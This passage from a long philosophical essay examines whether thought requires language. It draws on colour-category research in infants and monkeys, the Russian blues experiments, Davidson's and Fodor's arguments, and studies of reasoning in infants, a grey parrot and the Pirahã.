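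Later in the same chapter, Saussure says that any difference the mind perceives between concepts tends to be expressed by a distinct signifier. This seems to imply that the mind perceives the difference first. There is no contradiction if he means people who already have a language and notice something new within its divisions. This reading is reasonable, but it implies that speakers can form ideas that their language has not yet marked off.

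Another objection is that languages agree in some of the ways they divide thought. If thought had no structure and convention alone decided where to divide it, unrelated languages should divide it in unrelated places. Researchers have been able to test this prediction for colour.

### Colour categories before colour words

Hues shade into one another without gaps. According to *NICE*, a paper on a computer model of colour naming, people can tell apart nearly 2 million colours, but an ordinary person can recall only about 30 colour categories. Although such a range could be divided in many ways, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in 1969 that languages draw their basic colour categories from a common set. As summarised in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020), they held that a language has between two and eleven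 such categories and acquires them in a partly fixed order, though they allowed that Russian might have twelve. Critics hold that languages divide the colours arbitrarily, and many researchers now take a position in between.

Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, looked for colour categories in infants. To compare these directly with the categories in language, they used the same array of colours that earlier researchers had used to record the colour words of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a later reanalysis of their data, reports that infants aged four to six months saw one hue over eight trials, and then a new one. Infants tend to look longer at things that seem new to them, so longer looking at the second hue suggests that they saw it as a different kind of colour. Separate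 groups saw 13 different pairs, made from 14 hues of the same lightness.

The infants grouped the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*. Skelton had expected some resemblance to the patterns found across languages, but was surprised by how closely they matched. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, link the boundaries to an early stage of vision that compares signals from different types of light-sensitive cell. They suggest that adults' colour words form around these boundaries. If so, some of the divisions that Saussure attributed to language would begin in perception, before a child learns words.

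Brain measurements support the same conclusion. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants* (2016), Kuriki, Yang and colleagues showed infants aged five to seven months a display that alternated once a second, either between green and blue or between two greens. Blood oxygen over parts of the visual system rose more for green and blue. The researchers had matched the size of the two colour changes on a standard scale, but distances on such scales do not correspond exactly to how different two colours look, so part of the effect could come from the scale.

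Skelton and colleagues tested infants from only one culture. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *The origin of color categories*, that infants of several months have already had a good deal of cultural exposure, so their categories need not be innate. That is a good argument against innateness, but it helps Saussure less, because a five-month-old who has seen plenty of coloured toys still has no colour words. His better defence is that an infant can treat two hues as different in kind without having the idea of red, at least if an idea is something one can use in a judgement. The infant results are evidence against his statement that nothing is distinct before language, but much weaker evidence against the claim that there are no concepts before language.

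Garside and colleagues tested four macaque monkeys, which see colour almost exactly as people do. Each monkey saw a coloured disc, waited for less than a second, and then had to look at the matching disc among four. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials with 64 colours from the whole circle of hues. If a monkey had a colour category, its mistakes should have leaned towards the centre of that category. All four monkeys seemed to share two categories, a peach and a teal, but a closer analysis showed that colours in those regions look more alike than the standard scale implies, so the monkeys confused them in both directions. When Garside and colleagues reanalysed results from people, they found the same flaw in the scale but also signs of real, shared categories.

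One monkey did have a colour category of its own, for pea green. This was only one animal, and it had a small injury to its visual cortex, though the experimenters kept the discs within the intact part of its vision. If the result holds up, a creature without language can form a colour category. But the monkeys did not share categories, and Garside and colleagues suggest that people come to agree on theirs through language. This fits Saussure's claim that no individual can fix a single value without a community.

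It is not clear why infants should share categories when monkeys with the same kind of eyes do not. The two experiments used very different measures, and infants, unlike monkeys, grow up among people who sort things by colour. The monkeys mostly confused neighbouring hues, so they experienced the colours in an order, even without shared boundaries. Saussure did not consider that thought before language could be like this, with some things closer together than others but no sharp lines between them. Languages might then have similar categories because people drew boundaries at convenient places in the same order. This would explain the similarities without assuming a full set of ideas in advance, but it would still mean that thought before language was not the shapeless mass Saussure described.

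### Sapir, Whorf and the Russian blues

Saussure's thesis is about the difference between having a language and having none. This makes it distinct from linguistic relativity, with which it is easily confused. Linguistic relativity, often called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis after the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, is the claim that speakers of different languages think or perceive differently because of their languages. If all languages divided thought in the same way, Saussure could be right and there would be no relativity. There could also be relativity if Saussure were wrong, because people might have distinct ideas before they could talk and their languages might later draw their attention to different ones. The two claims are connected only because Saussure also held that languages differ, which means that if all distinct ideas come from language, speakers of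 different languages must have different ideas.

Colour is also where researchers have most often tested relativity. In a common experiment people see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that English speakers do better when one of the pair is green and the other blue than when both are green or both are blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different names in their own language. The psychologist Steven Pinker was unimpressed by memory experiments of this kind, because people who remember both how a colour looked and what they called it have two chances to get the answer right, and that doesn't show that they saw it differently.

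Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, designed an experiment to meet this criticism. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must call a light blue *goluboy* and a dark blue *siniy*. Participants saw three blue squares and had to pick, as fast as possible, which of the bottom two was identical to the top one. All three squares stayed in view, so there was little to remember. The experiment used 20 shades of blue, and the analysis covered 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers.

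When the shades were similar, the Russian speakers answered in 1,164 milliseconds on average if the two bottom squares fell on opposite sides of their own *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary, and in 1,288 if both fell on the same side. English speakers showed no such advantage. Winawer and colleagues then had people silently rehearse an eight-digit number during the task to keep their language system busy. This removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but having to remember a pattern of black squares instead did not. When the shades were less similar, there was no advantage in any condition.

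This looks like a modest form of linguistic relativity. The effect was about an eighth of a second on hard comparisons. If learning Russian had permanently changed how people see blue, rehearsing a string of digits should not have cancelled the effect. Winawer and colleagues concluded that people were using language as they made each decision.

Martinovic and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage at the boundary between the two blues. Their first experiment tested 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls, 11 of whom had English as their first language. Participants compared 15 of the original 20 blues, with 40 trials for each pair of shades instead of the earlier study's four. The boundary had no reliable effect on speed in either group. Most of these Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states, which might have blurred the distinction for them, so the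 second experiment tested 20 people in Moscow who spoke only Russian or had learned English late. They registered the design of this experiment in advance and again found no advantage at the boundary.

Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the 2007 result came from the dark shades. Darker blues are harder to tell apart against a light background, and comparisons within one category included more of them. The Russian speakers in 2007 were also slower overall than the English speakers, at 1,085 milliseconds against 938, and slowness tends to exaggerate such differences. This explanation is plausible, but it does not easily account for the effect of rehearsing digits, because dark pairs should have stayed slow whatever people were rehearsing. They did not repeat that part of the experiment.

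They did find an effect on naming. When participants sorted single squares into two groups, Russian speakers switched from dark to light more abruptly than the controls did. But the boundary moved when the experimenters showed more dark squares or more light ones. The Russian boundary between light blue and green did not move under the same treatment. So the division peculiar to a few languages was less stable than one that many languages share.

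Other results are also mixed. Martinovic and colleagues list several failures to replicate the finding that colour boundaries matter more on the right side of the visual field, which feeds the half of the brain where most people process language. They also cite work showing that Korean speakers compare colours faster across a boundary that Korean words mark, but cannot detect smaller differences there than elsewhere. In *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, people were no more sensitive to colour differences around the boundary between purple and pink than elsewhere. Pink was also missing from the infants' categories.

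*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares a simulated network that learned only from colours with one that also learned labels for them, using two labels for blue, as in Russian. On average, the labels raised the number of artificial neurons specific to one shade of blue from about 26 to 29, so most of that separation existed without words. The labels had a larger effect on greens, which had a single label, raising the number of neurons shared between shades from about 6 to 16. The simulation shows that labels can adjust divisions that perception has already begun to make, though it cannot show that brains do the same.

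In the 2007 study, Winawer and colleagues asked everyone to sort the 20 blues into two groups. With the shades numbered from lightest to darkest, Russian speakers put the boundary at 8.7 on average and English speakers put it at 8.6. The English speakers were sorting the shades into "light blue" and "dark blue", so they still had phrases to help them. But they drew the distinction almost exactly where Russian speakers do, although English has one basic word for blue where Russian has two. If English speakers can distinguish *goluboy* from *siniy* in this way, a French speaker can have separate ideas of sheep and mutton.

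## Davidson's argument from belief and Fodor's mental language

In 1975 two American philosophers took opposite positions on whether anyone could think before learning to talk. Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts. Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* that nobody could learn to talk without already having a language to think in. Davidson asked what it takes to have a belief, and Fodor asked what kind of mind could combine ideas and learn words. Neither relied on the history of words, as Müller had, or on comparisons between languages, as Saussure had.

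### A dog at the wrong tree

Davidson returned to the subject in "Rational Animals" (1982), where he discussed a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, and it rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm said that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would very probably be right.

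Davidson doubted this. By "thoughts" he meant beliefs, desires, intentions and other states whose content one can give in a clause beginning with "that", such as the belief that the cat is up the oak. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs his argument in steps close to these:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has many beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
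3. A creature that has the concept of belief understands that a belief can be mistaken.
4. A creature can understand this only if it shares a language with others and interprets what they say.
5. So a creature without a language has no thoughts.

Davidson's conclusion is closest to developmental dependence, but it covers every belief, and he meant it as a claim about what belief is. He denied that thought is made of words, or that either thought or language can fully explain the other.

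The dog comes fairly close to meeting the requirement of having many beliefs. If it thinks that the cat is up the oak, it presumably also expects cats to stay in trees for a while and knows that it cannot follow them. Davidson thought that a belief about a tree also needs a background of general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow and need water, though he gave no fixed list. The dog has no opinions about what trees need, but neither does a toddler who has just learned the word "tree". Without a list, it is hard to see why knowing what cats do in trees would not be enough. Davidson concluded from this part of the argument only that there probably cannot be much thought without language.

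It is less obvious that a believer needs the concept of belief. The dog is attending to the cat, not to its own state of mind. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the answer depends on how much the concept includes, and tests several versions in the section *Davidson's Master Argument*. In a demanding version, having the concept requires understanding that another person can believe something false. Psychologists test this by asking children, for example, where a person will look for a toy that was moved while that person was away. Most think children get this right only at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Some psychologists reply that infants pass simpler tests that involve no talking. So either belief does not require the concept of belief or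 the concept does not require language, and in both cases one of Davidson's steps is false.

Davidson may have had a less demanding concept in mind. In his example, if he believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty, he comes to believe that his earlier belief was false. His surprise therefore involves a belief about a belief. Suppose the cat miaows from the maple, and the dog breaks off and runs across. The dog may have realised that it was wrong, or the new sound may just have sent it in a new direction. Davidson thought that changes in behaviour could not settle this. In a later essay he compared toilet training to fixing a bath so that it will not overflow, because nothing in either case learns that what it did before was incorrect.

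Roskies replies that infants and monkeys show surprise without language. In a study by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched two toys go behind a screen one after the other, and looked longer when the screen came down to reveal only one. This is good evidence that they noticed a mismatch with what they expected, but weaker evidence that they thought of their expectation as false, which is what Davidson meant by surprise. If he insists on surprise in that sense, though, he has to explain why a creature must be capable of it to believe anything at all. To think that a belief of mine was false, I must already have had the belief. As Roskies says, the steps of Davidson's argument all look true only if "the concept of belief" changes its meaning between them.

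### The surveyor's baseline

The claim that only language can give a creature the idea of error rests on an analogy. Davidson imagines being bolted to the ground, where he could tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move about can sight the object from each end of a baseline and calculate its distance from the two angles and the baseline's length. Davidson thought that a solitary creature is like the person bolted down, because it has nothing with which to contrast its own view of things. Language acts as the baseline between two creatures, because talking lets them compare their views of the same object, and when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

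This explains how language could give someone the idea of error, but Davidson needed to show that nothing else could. In "Rational Animals" he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this", adding that he could not see how else a creature could get the idea. Ludwig suggests two ways it might do so without language. First, a walker sees a man standing on a hillside, comes closer and finds a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so the walker has to give up some belief, and has a use for the idea of a false belief without anyone to talk to. Second, a creature might contrast its own view with that of another creature that also lacks language.

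The walker is a particularly difficult case for Davidson because, in his own analogy, a single surveyor takes both sightings. Someone who remembers an earlier view of the hillside can compare it with the present one. The dog might do the same when it hears the cat in the maple. Ludwig's example shows that having nobody to talk to would not prevent a dog from thinking of itself as mistaken, though it does not show that dogs ever do.

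Even if the idea could come only from language, the ability to use language might be enough. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to take part in linguistic exchanges, not that it must have done so. A person who had grown up alone might then have thoughts, though the dog still would not.

Davidson also used the triangle to explain what a thought is about. The oak causes the dog to bark, but so does the light that reaches the dog's eyes, and it is not obvious why the dog's thought should be about the oak rather than the light. The same problem arises for people's thoughts. Davidson said that when two creatures respond in similar ways to the same thing and also respond to each other, the thought is about the cause they share, which in this case is the oak. Ludwig finds this of little help,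 and Montminy denies that it settles whether thoughts are about distant objects or about patterns closer to the senses.

### The oldest tree in sight

Davidson had a separate reason for doubting that the dog has a belief. Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in sight and also the tree the cat climbed last time. A person could believe that the cat is up the oak, that it is up the oldest tree in sight, or that it is up the tree it climbed last time. These are different beliefs, since someone can be sure that the cat is up the oak without knowing how old the oak is. Davidson thought it hard even to make sense of asking which of them the dog has. If nothing distinguishes one belief from another in the dog's case, it is doubtful that the word "belief" has its usual meaning.

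Some of these descriptions are easier to rule out than Davidson suggests. Nothing the dog does depends on the age of a tree, so we have no reason to credit it with a thought about age. We could test whether it remembers the oak from last time, for instance by watching whether it heads for the oak before the cat has picked a tree. Such tests would still leave several descriptions open, but so does the behavior of people who say nothing. In Davidson's own example, someone pulls on both ends of a string, and their purpose is unclear until we learn that they want to break it.

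The difficulty might also come from English. The dog may group the things that cats can climb and dogs cannot, including trees, high fences and sheds. English has no word for that group, just as it has no exact equivalent of *mouton*. The dog could then have a definite belief that we can report only approximately in English.

A simpler argument for attributing a belief to the dog is that the belief explains what the dog does. Davidson answered that one could also explain the path of a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wants to destroy an aircraft. The warning is fair, but Davidson's general method for finding out what people think is to look for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of their behaviour. Roskies points out that he would apply this method to a person who said nothing. It also works well for many things animals do, such as choosing where to look for food. To exclude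 animals, Davidson needs an independent reason for giving speech a special status, and the argument from the concept of belief does not provide one.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor could accept Malcolm's account of the dog. In his theory, to believe something is to have a sentence of Mentalese, the mental language, that one draws conclusions from and, given suitable desires, acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who has one mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and who produces from these a third meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal. Fodor held that such steps depend only on the form of the sentences, which is why a physical thing such as a brain or a computer can carry them out. If the dog has a language of this kind, there is a fact about which sentence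 it is acting on when it barks at the oak. Davidson's question about the oldest tree would then have an answer, even if nobody could translate the dog's sentence.

Fodor's argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can think of Mary giving a test tube to John's daughter, to his daughter's daughter, to her daughter, and so on, limited only by memory, attention and time. A finite mind could do this if it had a stock of symbols and rules for combining them that it could reapply to the results. Critics object that nobody has ever had an infinite number of thoughts, so there may be no unlimited ability to explain. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), who defend the theory, add in their encyclopedia entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that people easily have thoughts that are completely new to them, such as wondering how much fresh citrus fruit goes to Antarctic research stations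 in a year.

Fodor developed the argument from systematicity with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988. It starts from the observation that anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. A tourist with a phrasebook, by contrast, may know only one of the two sentences. Fodor's explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. The argument does not depend on people being able to think infinitely many thoughts.

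Fodor and Pylyshyn directed this argument at connectionists, who explain the mind as a neural network. They granted that a network could represent both thoughts. But a network that represents only one is just as easy to build, so being a network does not explain why every thinker has both abilities. Some critics answered that people are less systematic than Fodor supposed. Others argued that evolution would favour systematic minds whatever they were made of, or that a network's activity can encode the parts of a thought without containing them as separate pieces.

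Rothschild quotes Carruthers writing in 2002 that neural networks had succeeded mostly at recognising patterns. Language models now do far more than that. Fodor could reply that a network may develop something like symbols during training. That may be so, but its designers did not have to put them there.

Both arguments leave open whether the language of thought is English. English is productive and systematic, so if people thought in English, their thoughts would be too. Most of the evidence that thought has these properties also comes from what people say and understand. Animals could provide better evidence. Baboons track the rank of each family in the troop and of each member within a family, and can apparently fit any number of newcomers into this ranking. Porot and Mandelbaum, who mention this example, admit that the interpretation is controversial.

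Fodor's argument about learning words is the one that gives a reason to think the mental language isn't English. He assumed that children learn what words mean by guessing and checking. A child hears "cat", guesses that it stands for cats, and checks whether this fits what people say. But to make that guess, the child must already be able to represent cats. Since this applies to every word, a child needs some means of representing things before learning a first language. If Fodor's argument works, Saussure was wrong to think that word and idea become distinct together, and Davidson was wrong to think that children enter the domain of thought by learning to communicate.

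So Fodor agreed with Müller that people cannot think without signs, but he denied that the signs belong to English or any other natural language. Mentalese has no sounds, and nobody uses it to communicate. His theory is a version of the expressive view, with an added account of what thoughts are made of.

### Regress and innateness

An old objection is that the argument about learning words leads to an infinite regress. If nobody can learn a language without already having one, then learning Mentalese requires another language, learning that one requires yet another, and so on. Fodor answered that nobody learns Mentalese, because it is innate. A similar regress seems to arise for understanding. If people understand "cat" by representing in Mentalese that it stands for cats, they might seem to need another language to understand the Mentalese word. The usual reply is that people think in Mentalese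 without ever interpreting, observing or reflecting on its sentences.

These replies are enough to stop both regresses. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, also reject the more general charge that a mental language has the very features it is meant to explain. Even if the regress about learning were real, it would not affect the arguments from productivity and systematicity, because neither depends on how anyone learns to speak.

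The claim that Mentalese is innate is harder to accept. It seems to imply that people are born with a mental word for carburetors, and critics including Patricia Churchland and Hilary Putnam rejected innateness on this scale. But Fodor only meant that people do not learn their concepts. He agreed that a newborn cannot think about carburetors and that people become able to do so through experience, but he denied that the experience works as evidence for a hypothesis. To learn by guessing and checking that a new concept covers things that are green or triangular, a person has to consider that hypothesis, which requires already having the concept. So he thought that experience must produce concepts in some other way, perhaps much as exposure to a virus produces a cold.

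This answer raises a problem for his argument about words. If a child can get the concept of a cat from experience without testing a hypothesis, the child might also get the concept and the word together that way. Fodor's argument requires guessing and checking to be the only way to learn what words mean. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build new concepts out of old ones, partly by analogy, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that neural networks can learn new concepts. Fodor objected that Carey's account assumes the concepts it is supposed to explain, but he admitted that his own account of how people acquire unlearned concepts was sketchy.

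The argument still shows that a child who learns "cat" must be able to pick out cats and notice that they are alike, or hearing the word around cats would not help. This is a problem for Saussure's view that thought without language is a shapeless mass. But a child could have this ability without having a sentence in its head.

### Six marks of a mental language

More recent defenders of Fodor's hypothesis rely less on arguments about what any mind must be like. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, collect evidence from across the cognitive sciences and argue that a language of thought explains it better than the alternatives do. They look for six properties:

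- Thoughts have separate parts. One can remove "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but one cannot remove the red from a picture of the dog and leave the dog's shape in place.
- A part stays the same when its role changes, as the symbol for Louise does whether she drives Abdel or he drives her.
- Thoughts apply a predicate to something, and so can be true or false. "Pigs fly" is false.
- Some parts are logical words such as "not" and "if".
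- Thoughts lead to others automatically because of their form. Someone who remembers that the coffee has run out, and that one should go to the shop when it does, simply arrives at the thought of going to the shop.
- Thoughts can be about abstract things, such as justice, that are hard to picture.

A mental language need not have all six, but finding one should make the others more likely. Logic is a demanding test because thinking in images or maps can look like logical reasoning. Someone can picture a park with no rabbit in it without thinking that there is *not* a rabbit in the park. Similarly, a dog that finds no cat in the oak and tries the maple may have reasoned that the cat is not in the oak and so must be in the maple, or it may just have stopped expecting a cat in one place and started expecting it in the other.

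Porot and Mandelbaum think that if adults have a language of thought, infants and other species almost certainly have one too, though not necessarily the same one. A grey parrot, a one-year-old and the adult visual system might each use a different mental language, with its own basic concepts and rules. This prediction matters most for the dispute because English also has all six properties, so finding them in an adult's reasoning does not show that the adult is reasoning in Mentalese. Evidence of the properties in a parrot, or in parts of vision that language does not affect, would show that they do not depend on English.

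Critics have disputed both the evidence and how much it shows. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that human thinking does not fit what the hypothesis predicts about separate parts, roles and logical words, and that the hypothesis describes how people ought to think. Another reply, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), treats mental language as a sometimes useful simplification, although the underlying processes never fully meet its requirements. Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts that thoughts have structure but rejects Fodor's further claim that thinking is computation with symbols. He thinks Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors defend only the claim about structure.

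If Chalmers is right, the recent defence is easier to accept than Fodor's theory but rules out less. A neural network with no built-in symbols could have structured thoughts. Because no single property is essential, it is also hard to say what a creature would have to lack for the defenders to agree that it had no mental language. The hypothesis is most useful when applied to a particular ability and compared with a particular rival, such as a map.

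### Thinking about thoughts

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez agrees with Fodor that creatures without a natural language can have beliefs, but in *Thinking without Words* (2003) he argues that they cannot think about thoughts.

To think about a thought, for instance to ask whether it is true or what follows from it, someone has to hold it in mind and examine it. Bermúdez argues that the thought must then take the form of a sentence in a natural language. A picture or a map does not show the structure on which logical relations depend. No map can represent, for example, the thought that if the cat is not in the oak, it is in the maple. A sentence of Mentalese would have the right structure, but people are not aware of such sentences and so cannot examine them.

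Fodor's defenders can't easily reject the point about Mentalese, because they make it themselves when they answer the regress about understanding. If thinkers never reflect on their mental sentences, they cannot use those sentences to reflect on their thoughts.

Bermúdez thus keeps Davidson's link between language and the concept of belief, but denies that a creature needs the concept in order to have beliefs. On his view, the dog can believe that the cat is up the oak and change its mind when it hears the miaow, but it cannot wonder whether its belief is true or think that another dog has been fooled. He predicts that animals and infants without language can respond to what others want and see, but cannot attribute beliefs to them. He also expects that they can learn that one thing follows another and act on it, but cannot consider whether an inference is valid.

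This makes the position easy to test, since an infant or ape that understood that someone else had a false belief would be a counterexample. Some psychologists think that infants do understand this. Bermúdez might say that the infants are responding to something simpler, such as where the person last saw a toy. But his argument also has a gap, because he assumes that a thinker must be conscious of a thought to think about it. If part of the mind can keep track of other people's beliefs without the thinker being aware of how, as other parts do with grammar or distance, that part would not need sentences that anyone can examine.

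### Combining the work of separate systems

Carruthers gives language a different role in *The cognitive functions of language*. He thinks the mind contains specialised systems that deal with things like the layout of a space, the properties of objects or the intentions of other people. Animals and infants have many of these systems too, and can form thoughts with them. But each system works with its own concepts, so something has to combine their results. Carruthers proposes that natural language does this in humans, because people can talk about all of these things and grammar lets them put several into one sentence.

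Suppose someone has hidden a toy in a room with one blue wall. One mental system represents the shape of the room, with a long wall to the left of a short one, and another represents the colour. A speaker can join the two in the phrase "to the left of the blue wall". According to Carruthers, the speaker puts the combined thought together by forming the sentence, which need not be spoken aloud or even conscious, rather than having the thought first and then reporting it. On his view, thoughts that combine different subjects depend constitutively on language.

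He therefore predicts that a creature without language can think well about space and about colour but will not combine the two in a single thought. Adults should also have trouble combining them while another task occupies their language system, so experimenters have kept people's speech busy during tasks that require the combination. Bermúdez's position does not imply either result, since a thought about a toy and a blue wall is not about another thought.

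Rothschild argues that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on natural language. He attributes this to language leaving out most of the detail. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, while thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes about 2.5. With so much less to process, a system can more easily predict what follows. This makes it plausible that language is a good medium for combining different subjects, which is part of what Carruthers needs. But Rothschild leaves open how far human abilities depend on language, and his argument does not require a mind made of separate systems.

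Fodor's argument about words is also a problem for Carruthers. A child who hears "to the left of the blue wall" for the first time has to work out what it means. If that requires relating the colour to the direction, the child must already be able to combine them. Carruthers could answer that the child understands each word through a separate system and that the grammar of the phrase combines their meanings. But grammar only puts the words in order, and something still has to use that order to find the right corner.

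Malcolm's dog may be a harder case. It recognises an animal, follows its path, expects it to try to escape and connects all of this with a particular tree. If the dog does this in one thought, it combines several subjects without language. Carruthers can say that evolution has connected certain systems directly, so that a hunting animal can use them together without being able to combine every pair. The prediction then has to be about unfamiliar combinations, and a good test would involve a combination that the animal's ancestors had no use for.

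## Thinking in infants, animals and people without a language

Melville Ballard lost his hearing as a small child and later taught deaf students in Washington. As an adult he wrote down what he remembered from the years before he learned to read and write, when he communicated with his family by gestures. On rides with his father he had begun to wonder how the world came into being. Once they passed a large old stump, and he asked himself whether the first man could have risen out of it. He dismissed the idea because the stump was only the remains of a tree, which had itself grown out of the ground. William James printed these memories in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) as proof that thought without language is possible.

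Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, wanted to ask Ballard whether he was sure he had translated his wordless thought into the right words. He said he did not know what anyone could conclude from such recollections about the past of the person who has them, though he did not accuse Ballard of misremembering. This goes further than ordinary doubt about memory, because nobody could check whether the boy asked how the world began or only felt puzzled in a way that the grown man knew how to put into words. Someone else on the ride could have corrected an ordinary mistake, such as where the stump stood.

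Wittgenstein's question leaves open whether the boy had such a thought. But even an accurate memory would prove less than James believed, because Ballard already had gestures, which Müller would have counted as signs. At most, it would show that a child can wonder about origins before learning English. James published another deaf man's recollections in 1892, but more recollections leave the same doubt. A better way to test whether thought needs language to develop is to give people and animals tasks while they lack the language in question.

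### Inference by elimination

If Fodor is right, infants may be able to reason with something like "or" and "not" before they know the words. Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, looked for such reasoning at 12 and 19 months. The infants watched films in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only the top visible, so the infants could not tell which it was. Then the screen dropped and revealed the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup. The cup turned out to hold the doll in half of the films and an umbrella in the other half.

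Like the infants in Wynn's study, infants of both ages looked longer at the impossible ending. The 19-month-olds looked at it for an average of 10.5 seconds and at the possible ending for 7.7, while the 12-month-olds averaged 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Each group had 24 infants. The infants might just have found it odd to see an umbrella twice in a row, so other groups saw a version in which the impossible ending showed two different objects and the possible ending showed the same object twice. Infants of both ages again looked longer at the impossible ending.

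Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also recorded the infants' gaze and pupil size when the umbrella came into view. Infants who had not seen which object went into the cup looked from the umbrella to the cup in 71% of trials, compared with 50% when they had seen it. Their pupils also widened more in the first case, as pupils often do when people think harder. Adults showed the same pattern, but faster.

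One-year-olds know few words, and children master "or" much later, so the experiments are good evidence that infants can identify a hidden object by elimination without words for the steps. They are weaker evidence that the infants thought "the umbrella or the doll, and not the umbrella, so the doll". Critics have suggested that the infants could have succeeded just by keeping track of objects. An infant who knows that there are two objects in two places, and sees the umbrella in one, might assign the doll to the other. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues accept that the infants' logic may build on this kind of ability. However, researchers reported in 2025 that infants were also surprised when someone acted against a preference that the infants could have worked out only by elimination. Object tracking is a less likely explanation for that result.

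Older children do surprisingly badly when they have to act on an inference. In a task that Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey published in 2016, an experimenter hides one sticker in one of two cups and a second sticker in one of two other cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of holding one. Children of three and over tended to choose the certain cup, but children of two and a half did not. Yet Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea report in *Logical language and the development of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism* that children of two and a half succeeded when the experimenter used words to rule out a cup.

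*Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026) disputes evidence suggesting that children under three could manage without this help. That evidence came from a version of the task in which the experimenter visibly took a sticker out of a cup. When children had more trials of this version, they did no better than in other versions. Older two-year-olds also failed a simpler task with three cups, in which one sticker is in a single cup and another is in one of the other two. The child only has to prefer a cup that certainly holds a sticker to one that may not, which requires no elimination.

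This suggests that two-year-olds have trouble telling what is certain from what is merely possible. A child who guesses where a sticker is and then treats the guess as a fact has no reason to prefer the certain cup. The infants watching the films did not have to compare a certainty with a possibility, which may be why they succeeded. Memory also improves between two and three, so learning words such as "might" and "or" may not be what makes the comparison possible. A spoken "not" may help simply by drawing attention to the relevant fact.

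In 2019 Irene Pepperberg and co-workers gave the three-cup and four-cup tasks to Griffin, a grey parrot, who succeeded at both and outperformed five-year-olds. Control trials ruled out the possibility that he had learned a rule such as "choose the cup next to the empty one". So an animal can prefer a certain reward to a possible one, and use the fact that one cup is empty to work out where the reward must be. Griffin's choices are much harder to explain as a habit than a dog's search of the maple after it finds no cat in the oak.

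But Griffin was only one bird, and he had some words, because Pepperberg's team had taught him English labels for objects and colours. He had almost no grammar, though, and nobody claims that he knew "or". *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* also cites some evidence of such reasoning in baboons and all the great apes. Baboons are a more useful comparison because nobody had taught them labels. The evidence from apes is mixed, and *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) describes the role of inference in animals' decisions as intensely debated. At least some inference by exclusion seems not to need language. This counts against Davidson if acting on such an inference requires a belief, but he would have denied that it does.

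### Matching and remembering exact numbers

Without counting, infants and many animals can keep track of up to about three things individually and estimate larger quantities. The typical error in these estimates grows in proportion to the quantity. Psychologists measure this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of someone's estimates divided by their average. If it is 0.15, estimates of four things have a standard deviation of 0.6, and estimates of ten things have one of 1.5. Assuming that the estimates follow a bell curve around the right answer and that people round to the nearest whole number, they will be exactly right about 60% of the time with four things, but only 26% of the time with ten. To show that someone can handle exact numbers without counting words, an experimenter has to show that they are exactly right more often than estimation alone would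 predict.

Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven adults of the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon. He took their only number words to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". He set out batteries or nuts and asked the adults to lay out the same number of batteries. When they only had to copy a simple row, they were right about three-quarters of the time, even with the longest rows. In most of the harder tasks, such as when they saw the objects for just a second, they did much worse with more than two or three objects. In another task, Gordon hid sweets in a box with fish drawn on the lid, then brought it back with a second box that had one fish more or fewer. People chose the box with the sweets only slightly more often than they would have by guessing, even when one box had three fish and the other had four.

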